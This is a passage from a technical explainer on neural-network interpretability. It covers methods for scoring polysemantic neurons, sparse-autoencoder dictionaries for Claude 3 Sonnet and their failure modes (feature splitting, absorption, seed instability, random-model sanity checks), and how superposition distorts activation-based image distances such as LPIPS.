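Suppose the second network has only two coordinates. It maps two pictures of cats to (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and two pictures of cars to (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The cat vectors add up to (1.8, 0.6) and the car vectors to (−0.6, 1.8). These sums are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0 and the polysemanticity score is 1. Clarity is 0.27.

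For a dog-head neuron, the network might place two left-facing heads at (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), and two right-facing heads at (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The totals now have a cosine of 0.8, which gives a polysemanticity score of 0.2. Clarity is 0.84. There are still two groups, but the low polysemanticity score indicates that they are close in meaning.

A neuron can have low clarity without being polysemantic, since its images may have distracting backgrounds or share only an abstract theme. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues also considered an alternative polysemanticity score, which measures how much clarity rises within each group after the split, but it performed worse in their user study.

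Larger and more accurate image classifiers reportedly tend to have more specialised, monosemantic neurons, while the older network VGG-16 has several polysemantic ones. This fits the superposition account, since more neurons per layer should reduce superposition. But these networks also differ in design and training, so layer width may not be the reason.

### Five descriptions for one neuron

PRISM, a method by Kopf and colleagues, gives each learned feature in a language model five descriptions. It samples 1,000 excerpts from across the top 1 per cent of activations, rather than taking only a handful of top examples. A sentence encoder turns the excerpts into vectors, which an algorithm sorts into five clusters. A language model then describes what the 20 excerpts with the highest activations in each cluster have in common. PRISM's polysemanticity score is the average cosine similarity between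 the five descriptions, and a lower score means a more polysemantic neuron.

The wider sample helps, but it can still be too narrow. For the invented neuron, the top 1 per cent of the 30,000 sentences is 300 sentences, made up of all 40 songs and 260 dates. PRISM would find those two meanings but miss the third, pockets.

Kopf and colleagues highlight a neuron in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL that earlier work had called "possibly monosemantic". PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and time periods in one cluster and indefinite articles in another. The two clusters may be related, because "a" often begins a quantity or time period, such as "a dozen" or "a week".

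The next table compares PRISM with earlier methods that produce a single label. Each score is the proportion of comparisons in which a text written to fit the label activated the learned feature more than a random text did.

| Learned features | Earlier single label | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons in GPT-2 XL | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
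| Sparse-autoencoder units for GPT-2 Small | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Sparse-autoencoder units for Gemma models | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

In Kopf and colleagues' results, PRISM's best description had the highest score only for the two sets of neurons. For the sparse-autoencoder units, it tied with the earlier labels in one case and did worse in the other. They nevertheless write that it had the highest score in every case.

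Taking the best of five also gives PRISM an advantage. With ten texts per label, five descriptions unrelated to the neuron would each average 0.5, but the best of them would average about 0.61 by luck. The scores of 0.85 and 0.71 are well above that, so PRISM usually finds at least one good description of a neuron. But the average description was only about as good as an earlier single label. If a neuron had five meanings and PRISM had described them all correctly, the average should be high too.

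Using more clusters improved the best description but worsened the average one. When Kopf and colleagues shuffled the sentences between clusters before writing the descriptions, the scores fell almost to chance. This is good evidence that the clusters contain information about what activates the neuron.

The main benefit of several descriptions should be that together they cover more of the text that activates the neuron. The comparison does not measure this coverage, only whether texts that fit a description activate the neuron. Single labels had failed on coverage in Huang and colleagues' tests, with a recall of 0.50.

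### When another network is the judge

PURE, SemanticLens and PRISM all rely on a second network to judge which examples belong together. SemanticLens and PRISM form their groups in the second network's space. PURE forms its groups from contributions inside the network under study, but Dreyer and colleagues used CLIP both to find polysemantic neurons and to judge whether PURE had separated their meanings. This is circular, because the second network has its own learned features, and researchers understand distances over those features no better than distances in the network under study.

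The second network can make a monosemantic neuron look polysemantic. Dreyer and colleagues describe a ResNet-50 neuron that seems to detect triangular shapes, which occur in both toy windmills and dogs' ears. CLIP places the windmills far from the dogs, so the neuron appears to have two meanings. PURE kept the two together, which lowered its score on the CLIP test. Dreyer and colleagues consider this a disadvantage of using CLIP, and ask whether the aim should be to separate images that look different or images that the network under study treats as different.

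PRISM could make the same mistake with text. A sentence encoder that sorts text by topic would put sentences about lending banks and river banks in separate clusters, so PRISM would give two quite different descriptions to a neuron that responds only to the word "bank".

The opposite error is also possible and is harder to notice. Suppose the second network is the invented layer in which cakes and wheels share a neuron, and the neuron under study activates on the photographs of the birthday cake and the bicycle. With one photograph in each group, the SemanticLens polysemanticity score is the cosine distance between the two photographs. The shared neuron lowers that distance from 0.89 to 0.29, so the neuron under study looks much closer to monosemantic than it should.

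Agreement between two models such as CLIP and DINOv2 is only weak evidence, because they may have learned similar features. Human judgements, like those in the SemanticLens user study, are better evidence. They show whether a score matches what people consider related, but people could make the same mistake about the triangle neuron as CLIP did. Running ResNet-50 on pictures of plain triangles, with no windmill or dog, would test that neuron without relying on another network's distances.

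## Sparse autoencoders and the features of Claude 3 Sonnet

Labelling methods try to describe a network's existing neurons in words. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the layer they want to understand. It replaces the layer's neurons with a larger set of new units, and researchers hope that each will respond to one thing and need only one label.

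### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder computes an activation for each of its units from the layer's activation vector x, then uses these activations to rebuild x. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, write the two steps as follows:

f_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

x′ = c + sum over all units i of f_i d_i

The weights e_i and the bias b_i determine when unit i activates. The unit adds the direction d_i to the rebuilt vector x′, and c is a fixed vector. Researchers call the full set of directions a dictionary.

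Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the average of this loss:

loss = |x − x′|² + λ × sum over all units i of f_i |d_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total activation, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the length of each direction, |d_i|, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

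Reconstruction alone cannot identify the features, because many sets of directions can rebuild the same vectors. The pentagon example, in which two neurons store five features, shows how the sparsity penalty helps. When the clock feature has strength 1, the activation vector is (0.309, 0.951), and several different sums of directions of length 1 equal this vector.

| Directions used | Amount of each | Total activation |
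|---|---|---|
| The two neurons' axes | 0.309 and 0.951 | 1.26 |
| Car and dog | 1.618 and 1.618 | 3.24 |
| Clock | 1 | 1 |

All three rebuild the vector perfectly, but the clock direction has the smallest penalty. If each of the five features appears alone equally often, a dictionary of the five feature directions has an average total activation of 1, compared with 1.26 for a dictionary based on the neurons' axes. Training therefore favours the underlying features, even without information about their names or directions.

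This works only if few features are active at once. A car and a dog together still produce the same vector as a weak clock, and the penalty is lower for the clock. Sparse recovery theory guarantees success under suitable conditions, but its basic results assume that the feature directions are known, whereas an autoencoder has to learn them.

### From a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first applied the method to a one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). The autoencoder had units for patterns such as Arabic script and DNA sequences. These labels were easy to check because each corresponds to a definite set of tokens, so the researchers could calculate how much more likely those tokens were when the unit was active.

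Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released in March 2024. They trained three dictionaries on activation vectors from the residual stream halfway through the model. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer takes as input and adds to. They counted a unit as dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

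| Units in the dictionary | Dead units | Live units, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

On average, fewer than 300 units were active on each token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activation vectors. The units did not capture the remaining variance, up to 35 per cent, so it has no labels.

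The units were largely distinct from the model's neurons. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent of units had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus label 100 random units and 100 random neurons, then predict their activations from the labels. The predictions were significantly better for the units.

### One unit followed through

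One unit in the largest dictionary responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To test this label, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 passages that activated the unit, sampled from across its range of activations. The ratings ran from 0, if the label was irrelevant to the passage, to 3, if the label cleanly identified the text that activated the unit. Nearly all the strongest activations were on references to the bridge, while some weaker ones were on references to other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks.

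These ratings measure specificity, or whether the bridge is present when the unit is active. They include weaker activations, which top-activating examples leave out, and they show that the label becomes less accurate as the activation falls. Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations, including interference between overlapping directions and a slightly wrong label. They argue that weak activations matter less because they have less effect on the model.

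The converse property, sensitivity, is whether the unit is active when the bridge is present. Templeton and colleagues found this much harder to measure and made only a basic check. They gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, and the unit had the highest average activation of all units in each language. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text.

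The Golden Gate Bridge feature is a favourable case because the researchers chose it for its straightforward meaning. Kopf and colleagues tested labels for other autoencoders' units using texts written to fit each label, which comes closer to measuring sensitivity. Those labels scored only slightly above chance.

### Changing the units

Templeton and colleagues then fixed the bridge unit at ten times its highest observed activation while the model answered questions, and Claude described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This supports the unit's label better than more matching passages would, because the label came only from texts that activate the unit, yet it predicted the effect of activating the unit in a conversation where it would otherwise have been inactive.

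Another unit activates on errors in computer code. It responded to division by zero and to a misspelt variable name in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers raised its activation to three times the maximum, the model produced an error message for code that had no error. When they set it to a large negative value, the model predicted the output that faulty code would have produced without the error.

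These settings are far outside the units' normal range, so they show what a direction can do to the output but not what it does in ordinary use. Another experiment examined ordinary use by setting units to zero while the model completed a passage in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by "John feels". The two units whose removal most reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" had labels about wanting to be alone and about sadness. Two other units, for the "be" in "want to be" and for the word "alone", were among the most active but less useful for explaining the answer.

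Shi and colleagues point out that the steering examples are selected successes and that the researchers tuned the steering strengths by hand. The experiments are good evidence for the labels of these units, but they do not show how many of the millions of other units would pass the same tests.

### What the dictionaries leave out

Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found units in their largest dictionary for only about 60 per cent of them. Concepts that appear more often in the training text are much more likely to have a unit. In a dictionary with 12 million live units, a concept that appears about once in 12 million tokens has an even chance of having its own unit. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live units to have the same chance.

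Templeton and colleagues think the model may have orders of magnitude more features than they found. Finding them all with current methods would take more compute than training the model did. They also suspect that models spread some features across several layers, which would make those features hard to recover from one layer.

The penalty introduces an error called shrinkage. Suppose an underlying feature has strength 1 and its unit's direction has length 1. If the unit's activation is f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the activation is 0.9 instead of 1, even though the unit's direction is exactly right.

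A more basic problem is that the loss is only a stand-in for what the researchers want. Nobody has a list of Claude's underlying features to check the dictionary against. But researchers can check whether the units stay the same when they change the dictionary's size or starting weights.

### One unit becomes eleven

The smallest Claude dictionary has one unit for San Francisco, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven, each for something more specific. Bricken and colleagues had seen the same effect, called feature splitting, in their one-layer model. A unit for base64, a way of writing data as text, split in a larger dictionary into three units, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

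Splitting does not necessarily make units harder to name. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an autoencoder with one unit for tokens that start with a capital "L" and another for tokens that start with a small "l". Both labels are clear, and whether one unit or two is more useful depends on the task.

But a split does not prove that the model makes the finer distinction. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025), who generated data from two overlapping clouds of points in 100 dimensions, with one underlying feature for each cloud. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed units had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two units. A larger dictionary can therefore split a feature simply because more directions fit the scattered points better.

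### The word "short" and the letter S

Chanin and colleagues found a more troublesome failure in autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Unit 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with "S", and its activations closely match the output of a linear classifier trained on the correct answers (F1 score of 0.81). But it doesn't activate on "short", even though the model can identify the word's first letter.

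Another unit, number 1085, activates on "short" instead. Its component along the "starts with S" direction is about a fifth as large as the main unit's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the rebuilt vector. When the researchers set unit 1085 to zero, the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. Removing only the "starts with S" component from the unit's direction eliminated this effect.

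Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and 5 of 100 words that start with "S" are "short". If each feature has its own unit, each of the other 95 words adds 1 to the penalty and each "short" adds 2, for a total of 95 + 10 = 105. If the "short" unit instead stores both features along a combined direction of length √2, the "starts with S" unit can stay inactive on that word. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the penalty falls to 95 + 5 × 1.41 ≈ 102.

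They confirmed this with four invented features stored at right angles. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared. The experiment involved no superposition, so the method can fail even when a layer has enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

The label "starts with S" is now wrong, but the top-activating examples cannot show this because they all start with "S". An accurate label would need a list of exceptions, such as "starts with S, but not 'short'", and that list would follow no rule, like the one for neuron 4e:55.

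Absorption also distorts distances. Suppose "sand" should activate only the "starts with S" unit, while "short" should activate both that unit and a unit specific to "short". Without absorption, their vectors over these two units are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the cosine distance between them is 0.29. With absorption, "short" activates only its own unit, so its vector becomes (0, 1) and the distance rises to 1, although nothing in the model has changed.

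Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. The average rate reached about 35 per cent in some autoencoders and was higher in larger and sparser ones. They consider their measure conservative because it misses cases where several units absorb a feature together, but it covers only first letters and depends on thresholds they set by hand. The example of "short" is well established, but nobody knows how common absorption is for concepts like deception or bias.

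### The same data, different units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the random seed, which sets their starting weights. For each pair, an algorithm matched the units one to one so that they were as similar as possible, once by the weights that activate the units and once by the units' directions. A unit counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

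Only 30 per cent of units were shared between runs with different seeds in dictionaries of 131,000 units for Meta's Llama 3 8B. The figure was 42 per cent in dictionaries of about 33,000 units for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even with nine seeds for Pythia 160M, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's units appeared in no other run.

Units that appeared in more runs had better labels on average, but a unit can have an accurate label even if a second autoencoder does not find it. One such unit responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other run was almost perpendicular to it and responded to fragments of words.

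The result depends on how researchers train the autoencoder and what they count as a match. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK autoencoders, which have no penalty and instead keep only the k most active units for each input. The older type, with ReLU and a penalty, gave more consistent units. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active units per input reduced it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained two dictionaries of only 3,072 units with different seeds. In one dictionary, 94 per cent of the units had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a unit in the other. This test is looser because several units can match the same partner.

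### Taking Einstein apart

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary contains what they call canonical units. These would be unique, complete and atomic (impossible to divide into smaller meaningful parts).

Researchers tested the completeness of smaller dictionaries by adding units from larger ones trained on the same layer. Some units duplicated what the smaller dictionary already had and made its reconstruction worse. Others improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionary had been missing information. In one case, adding all the units without a close match in the smaller dictionary reduced the squared error by about 10 per cent.

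One way to test whether a sparse autoencoder's units are atomic is to train a second autoencoder on the directions of the first. In one such test, the second autoencoder had 2,304 units to reconstruct the 49,152 directions of a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2. It explained 55 per cent of the variance in those directions, using about four active units for each. It broke a unit for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

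The penalty can favour such combinations. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. A dictionary of six units needs two of them to describe a blue square, for a total penalty of 2. A dictionary of nine can have a unit for each combination, and its "blue square" unit has a penalty of only 1.41. The larger dictionary therefore has the lower loss, even though it replaces six simple features with nine compound ones.

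This is a different problem from polysemanticity, because the parts of "blue square" belong together and the label is still clear. But "blue" no longer has a unit of its own, so someone looking for one might wrongly conclude that the model does not represent colour.

The Einstein result is not conclusive. Shi and colleagues note that the second autoencoder rebuilt only the units' directions, and that Leask and colleagues did not test whether the parts affect the model's behaviour. Related units also tend to have similar directions. For example, Templeton and colleagues found units for Alcatraz and other San Francisco locations close to the Golden Gate Bridge unit. Einstein's direction could therefore be close to that of "scientist" even if the model represents Einstein with a single feature.

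### Good labels in an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They trained sparse autoencoders on these randomized models, used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 units from each autoencoder, and tested the labels by fuzzing, the test with highlighted tokens.

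For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control, the researchers gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The labels therefore depended on consistent patterns in the text, but not on anything the network had learned.

The labels can still be correct. Even a random network turns each word into its own pattern of activations, so an autoencoder can find a unit for a single word and a labelling model can describe it accurately. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each unit. They found that units in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in random models mostly continued to respond to one or a few.

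Bricken and colleagues earlier found that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues saw a similar gap in their smallest models, but it narrowed in larger ones. They conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that an autoencoder has found learned features. A unit for sarcasm would be much better evidence than a unit for the word "bank".

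Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the autoencoder partly random instead of the model. In one version, they fixed the units' directions at random values. In another, each direction could turn by no more than 37 degrees from its random starting point. In a third, they fixed the weights that determine which inputs activate each unit. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for the quality of their labels, and ordinary ones scored 0.90. In a test of targeted changes to the model's output, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

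The 37-degree limit allows more learning than it may seem to, because a direction that starts perpendicular to an underlying feature can turn far enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. But labels for the fully fixed directions also scored well, so the label score is a poor test of whether directions match the underlying features.

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders could recover features that the researchers had chosen. They stored 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of units. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. These three still explained about 71 per cent of the variance, which is comparable to the figure for Claude. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43 per cent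 of the features, and 99.9 per cent when all features were equally common. The features could therefore be recovered, at least in the easier case, but an autoencoder could produce a good reconstruction without recovering most of them.

### The case for using the units anyway

Several of the critics still consider sparse autoencoders useful. Paulo and Belrose describe a dictionary as a practical way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. On this view, two dictionaries can differ and both be good, and a label only has to be accurate for the unit it describes.

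This is a reasonable defence of the Golden Gate Bridge unit. Its label predicted both which texts would activate it and what would happen when researchers changed the unit's activation, and neither result depends on another autoencoder finding the same unit. The same argument gives weaker support to a claim that something is absent. If no unit for deception is active, the dictionary may lack such a unit, or a more specific unit may have absorbed it.

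A second defence is that dictionaries can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and by default it answered that it had. One of the units active just before its answer was for internal conflict. When the researchers raised that unit's activation, the model answered that it still had the word. They say they might not have thought to look for internal conflict in advance.

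Simpler methods currently work better than sparse autoencoders for concepts that researchers can name in advance. Shi and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 500 concepts and found that five methods trained on labelled examples detected the concepts better than autoencoder units did. In another comparison, classifiers built on autoencoder units did worse on average than ordinary classifiers, even when labelled examples were scarce or contained errors.

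Shi and colleagues also separate the failures of sparse autoencoders from the question of superposition. Absorption occurs even when features are at right angles, and a score that random directions can pass is not evidence of how the model stores its features. The model's features could be distinct even if a sparse autoencoder mixes them up.

### Whether newer methods give stable units

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) suggests that the stability of units across seeds depends heavily on k. After training on a billion tokens, about 64 per cent of units were stable with k = 64, 56 per cent with k = 128 and almost none with k = 256. More training generally increased stability at the two lower settings but made little difference at the highest.

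The same work found that six measurements from a single run can predict which units are stable. Predictions based on these measurements ranked a stable unit above an unstable one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for predictions based only on how often each unit activates. This could help researchers decide which labels deserve attention.

Some apparent improvements in autoencoders may come from how researchers train or test them. Shi and colleagues describe archetypal autoencoders, whose units seemed unusually consistent between runs. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that these runs had all started from the same directions, and that the design gave no advantage when the starts were independent.

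Another variant, the Matryoshka autoencoder, trains nested dictionaries in which the first units must rebuild the vector without the later ones. This should leave room for both general and specific concepts. However, Shi and colleagues point out that the design imposes a hierarchy in advance and does not show that the model uses it. The Matryoshka autoencoder was also one of the three types that recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the known features in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

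Some features may not fit a single direction. Shi and colleagues describe work by Bhalla and colleagues (2026) in which Llama 3.1 8B's representations of years seem to lie along a curve. Most of the autoencoders they tested learned some units for particular decades and others for the last digit of the year. Each unit can be labeled accurately without any one label describing the curve.

In the most promising result, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that units which do not reappear individually in another run can still, as a group, span the same subspace, such as a plane within the larger space of activations. Different runs seem to recover the same plane but with different directions within it. The paper also builds dictionaries from units that were stable across runs and finds that better reconstruction went together with greater stability, so researchers may not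 have to sacrifice one for the other.

Distances within a plane can be stable across training runs even when the individual directions, and therefore their names, are not. Suppose two inputs have the coordinates (1, 0) and (0, 1) along the directions from one run, and a second run gives directions in the same plane rotated by 45 degrees. The Euclidean distance between the inputs is 1.41 in both runs, but the L1 distance falls from 2 to 1.41, and the number of coordinates that differ falls from two to one. A distance that counts or adds up differences in individual units can therefore depend on the random seed even when both runs capture the same information.

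## Image distances computed on mixed features

A distance between two images in a late layer combines the differences between their activations on each neuron. Suppose a mixed neuron has an activation of 0.9 for both a cat's face and the front of a car. The difference on that neuron is zero, so only the other neurons can add to the distance between the two images.

Suppose the layer also has a neuron for whiskers, with an activation of 0.8 for the cat, and one for shiny metal, with 0.7 for the car. The Euclidean distance is then √(0² + 0.8² + 0.7²) = 1.06. As with the cakes and wheels, this is shorter than it would be with separate neurons, but the photographs are still well apart. Without the whisker and metal neurons, the distance would be 0.

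A shared neuron can also make a distance too long. If a cat and a car each add 0.9 to the neuron's activation, a photograph of both produces 1.8 and a photograph of an empty street produces 0, so the distance between them is 1.8. With separate neurons for cats and cars, the distance would be √(0.9² + 0.9²) ≈ 1.27. Because sharing makes some distances too long and others too short, no single scale factor can correct for it.

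### Rotated features

Rotating a layer preserves the Euclidean distance between images because a smaller difference on one neuron is offset exactly by larger differences on others. For example, a 45-degree rotation moves two images with one feature each from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707). They now agree on the second neuron, as the cat and the car did, but their difference on the first has grown from 1 to 1.414, so they are as far apart as before. Rotation does affect other distance measures, as in the two autoencoder runs, and this can change which images count as closest.

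| Images compared | Distance | Separate neurons | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature and second feature | Euclidean | 1.414 | 1.414 |
| | L1 | 2 | 1.414 |
| | Changed coordinates | 2 | 1 |
| First feature and neither feature | Euclidean | 1 | 1 |
| | L1 | 1 | 1.414 |
| | Changed coordinates | 1 | 2 |

Before the rotation, the second pair is closer by all three measures. After the rotation, the two pairs are equally far apart in L1, and the first pair is closer by number of changed coordinates.

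The Euclidean result holds for any number of neurons. A rotation matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I, where I is the matrix that leaves every vector unchanged, so |Ry − Ry′|² = (y − y′)ᵀRᵀR(y − y′) = |y − y′|². Rotation can change the L1 distance, however. In a layer of n neurons, the L1 distance ranges from the Euclidean distance to √n times as much, or 64 times as much for 4,096 neurons.

This assumes that no ReLU acts on the rotated activations, since a ReLU would halve the Euclidean distance between the first two images.

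### Five directions in a plane

In superposition, even the Euclidean distance changes. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write the activation vector as y = Az. Here z lists the strengths of the underlying features, and each column of A is the direction that stores one of them. The inner product of two activation vectors is then zᵀGz′, where G = AᵀA is the Gram matrix. The squared distance follows from the same algebra:

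|y − y′|² = (z − z′)ᵀ G (z − z′)

If every direction has length 1 and d = z − z′, this becomes

|y − y′|² = sum over i of d_i² + sum over all i ≠ j of G_ij d_i d_j

The first sum is the squared distance between the underlying features. The second comes from overlaps between directions and is zero if the directions are all at right angles to each other.

The pentagon, which stores five features 72 degrees apart in two neurons, shows how large the second sum can be. Replacing a car with a clock gives a squared distance of 2 − 2 × 0.309 = 1.38, and replacing it with a dog gives 2 + 2 × 0.809 = 3.62. The next table gives the square roots.

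| First image | Second image | Distance in underlying features | Distance in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Clock | 1.414 | 1.18 |
| Car | Dog | 1.414 | 1.90 |
| Car and clock | None of the five | 1.414 | 1.62 |
| Car and dog | None of the five | 1.414 | 0.62 |
| Car and dog | Clock at strength 0.618 | 1.54 | 0 |

Mixing features can also change the order of distances. In the underlying features, a car at full strength is closer to a dog at half strength (1.12) than to a clock at full strength (1.414). In the layer, the car is further from the half-strength dog (1.43) than from the clock (1.18). Rotating the axes does not restore the original order, because a rotation leaves G unchanged.

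However, the distance in underlying features is not always the right standard, because it treats all features as equally unrelated, so a car is as far from a lorry as from a clock. If a network stores cars and lorries along similar directions, G brings them closer together, and most people would probably agree with the result. Templeton and colleagues' units for Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge, which have similar directions, may be an example. An off-diagonal entry of G can therefore represent either a learned similarity or interference, and the algebra is not enough to determine which.

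### Why sparse inputs keep their distances

Distortions as large as the pentagon's are unlikely in a wide layer with few active features. Suppose no two directions have an inner product larger than μ in absolute value, and two images differ in at most s features. Their squared distance in the layer then differs from their squared distance in the underlying features by at most a fraction (s − 1)μ of the latter. In the pentagon, μ is 0.809, so changing two features can cause an error of 81 per cent in the squared distance, which gives the distances of 0.62 and 1.90 in the table. If μ is 0.02 and each image has five active features, s is at most 10, so the error is at most 18 per cent in the squared distance and less than 10 per cent in the distance itself.

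Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, has a more general version called the restricted isometry property. It requires that, for some small ε and every d with at most s nonzero entries,

(1 − ε)|d|² ≤ |Ad|² ≤ (1 + ε)|d|²

Liu and colleagues explain that, for vectors with at most k nonzero entries out of n, random directions have this property with high probability if the number of neurons is on the order of k ln(n/k). For differences that involve at most 100 of a million features, this is about 920. The number of neurons needed could be several times larger, because the result leaves out a constant factor.

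The guarantee covers Euclidean distance but not L1 distance or the number of changed coordinates, since a feature spread over 1,000 neurons changes 1,000 coordinates when it appears. Training may also arrange feature directions less evenly than chance would. The guarantee also fails for images that activate thousands of features slightly. With μ = 0.02 and 1,000 changed features, the simple bound allows an error of nearly 2,000 per cent.

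### LPIPS, a distance on deep features

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known test of image distances computed from a network's activations, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. They wanted a distance that matches human judgement better than pixel distances do. For example, blurring a photograph changes its pixels only slightly, but people see a large change.

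Their distance, called LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), compares the activations of two image patches in several layers of a trained network. At each position in a layer, it takes the activations of all the channels (neurons that apply the same weights across the image) and scales this vector to length 1. It then computes

d(x, x₀) = sum over layers l of (1 ÷ H_l W_l) × sum over positions of |w_l ⊙ (ŷ − ŷ₀)|²

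Here ŷ and ŷ₀ are the scaled vectors for the two patches, and H_l and W_l are the height and width of the layer. The operator ⊙ multiplies each channel's difference by that channel's weight in w_l.

If all the weights are 1, each position contributes twice the cosine distance between the two vectors. In the invented layer where cakes and wheels share a neuron, the dog and bicycle photographs would have an LPIPS distance of 0.59. With separate neurons, it would be 1.77. Changing the weights can make the shared neuron count for more or less but cannot separate its two meanings.

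To test such distances, Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 human judgements. For most of these, people saw a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, shifts and compression, as well as the output of real software for tasks such as sharpening video and colouring photographs.

A distance's score is the share of human judgements it matches. If four of five people prefer one version and the distance gives the same ranking, it scores 80 per cent on that example. People do not score 100 per cent either, because they disagree with one another. If 80 per cent of people prefer one version, two people chosen at random agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent of the time.

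| Method | Agreement with human choices |
|---|---|
| Another person | 73.9% |
| AlexNet activations, weights fitted to human choices | 69.8% |
| AlexNet activations, equal weights | 68.9% |
| BiGAN, a network trained without human labels, equal weights | 68.4% |
| VGG activations, equal weights | 67.0% |
| Network with random weights | 64.3% |
| SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity | 63.1% |
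| Euclidean distance between pixels | 63.2% |

Distances computed on AlexNet's activations close just over half of the gap between pixel distances and people in judging image similarity, while distances from a network with random weights close only about a tenth. Most of the improvement therefore comes from training, although the training task did not involve judging similarity.

Fitting the channel weights to human choices added little. It raised AlexNet's score from 65.0 to 65.3 per cent on the output of real software, which was not used in the fitting. Fitting the whole of AlexNet to human choices lowered that score to 64.3 per cent.

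In the first task, people might have chosen for themselves which kind of similarity to consider, so Zhang and colleagues ran a second task that showed two patches for a second each and asked whether they were the same. The methods' scores on the two tasks correlated at 0.93, which suggests that the first task measured something stable about perception.

### Why LPIPS works on mixed features

Zhang and colleagues think perceptual similarity is a by-product of learning features that predict important structure in the world. In their comparison, networks that were better at classifying objects tended to match human similarity judgements better (a correlation of 0.64). Their view explains why the activations contain useful information, but not why mixed neurons do so little harm.

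The design of the test is probably the main reason. Both distorted patches come from the same original, so the test never requires judging whether a cat is closer to a car or to a fox. Zhang and colleagues chose small patches partly to keep high-level meaning out of the judgements. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, its activation can still change when a picture of a cat is blurred.

LPIPS also combines many channels (1,152 in AlexNet) at many positions, so if two images activate one channel similarly for different reasons, the distance changes little unless the same happens in many channels. It uses Euclidean distances between scaled vectors, which also protects it against rotation of the feature space. Superposition should affect it only mildly if few features are active at once.

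LPIPS uses most of the channels in AlexNet's fifth and last convolutional layer, even though neurons in later layers are more likely to be polysemantic, at least in InceptionV1. The fitted weights were zero for only 28 per cent of the channels in that layer, compared with about 80 per cent in the first.

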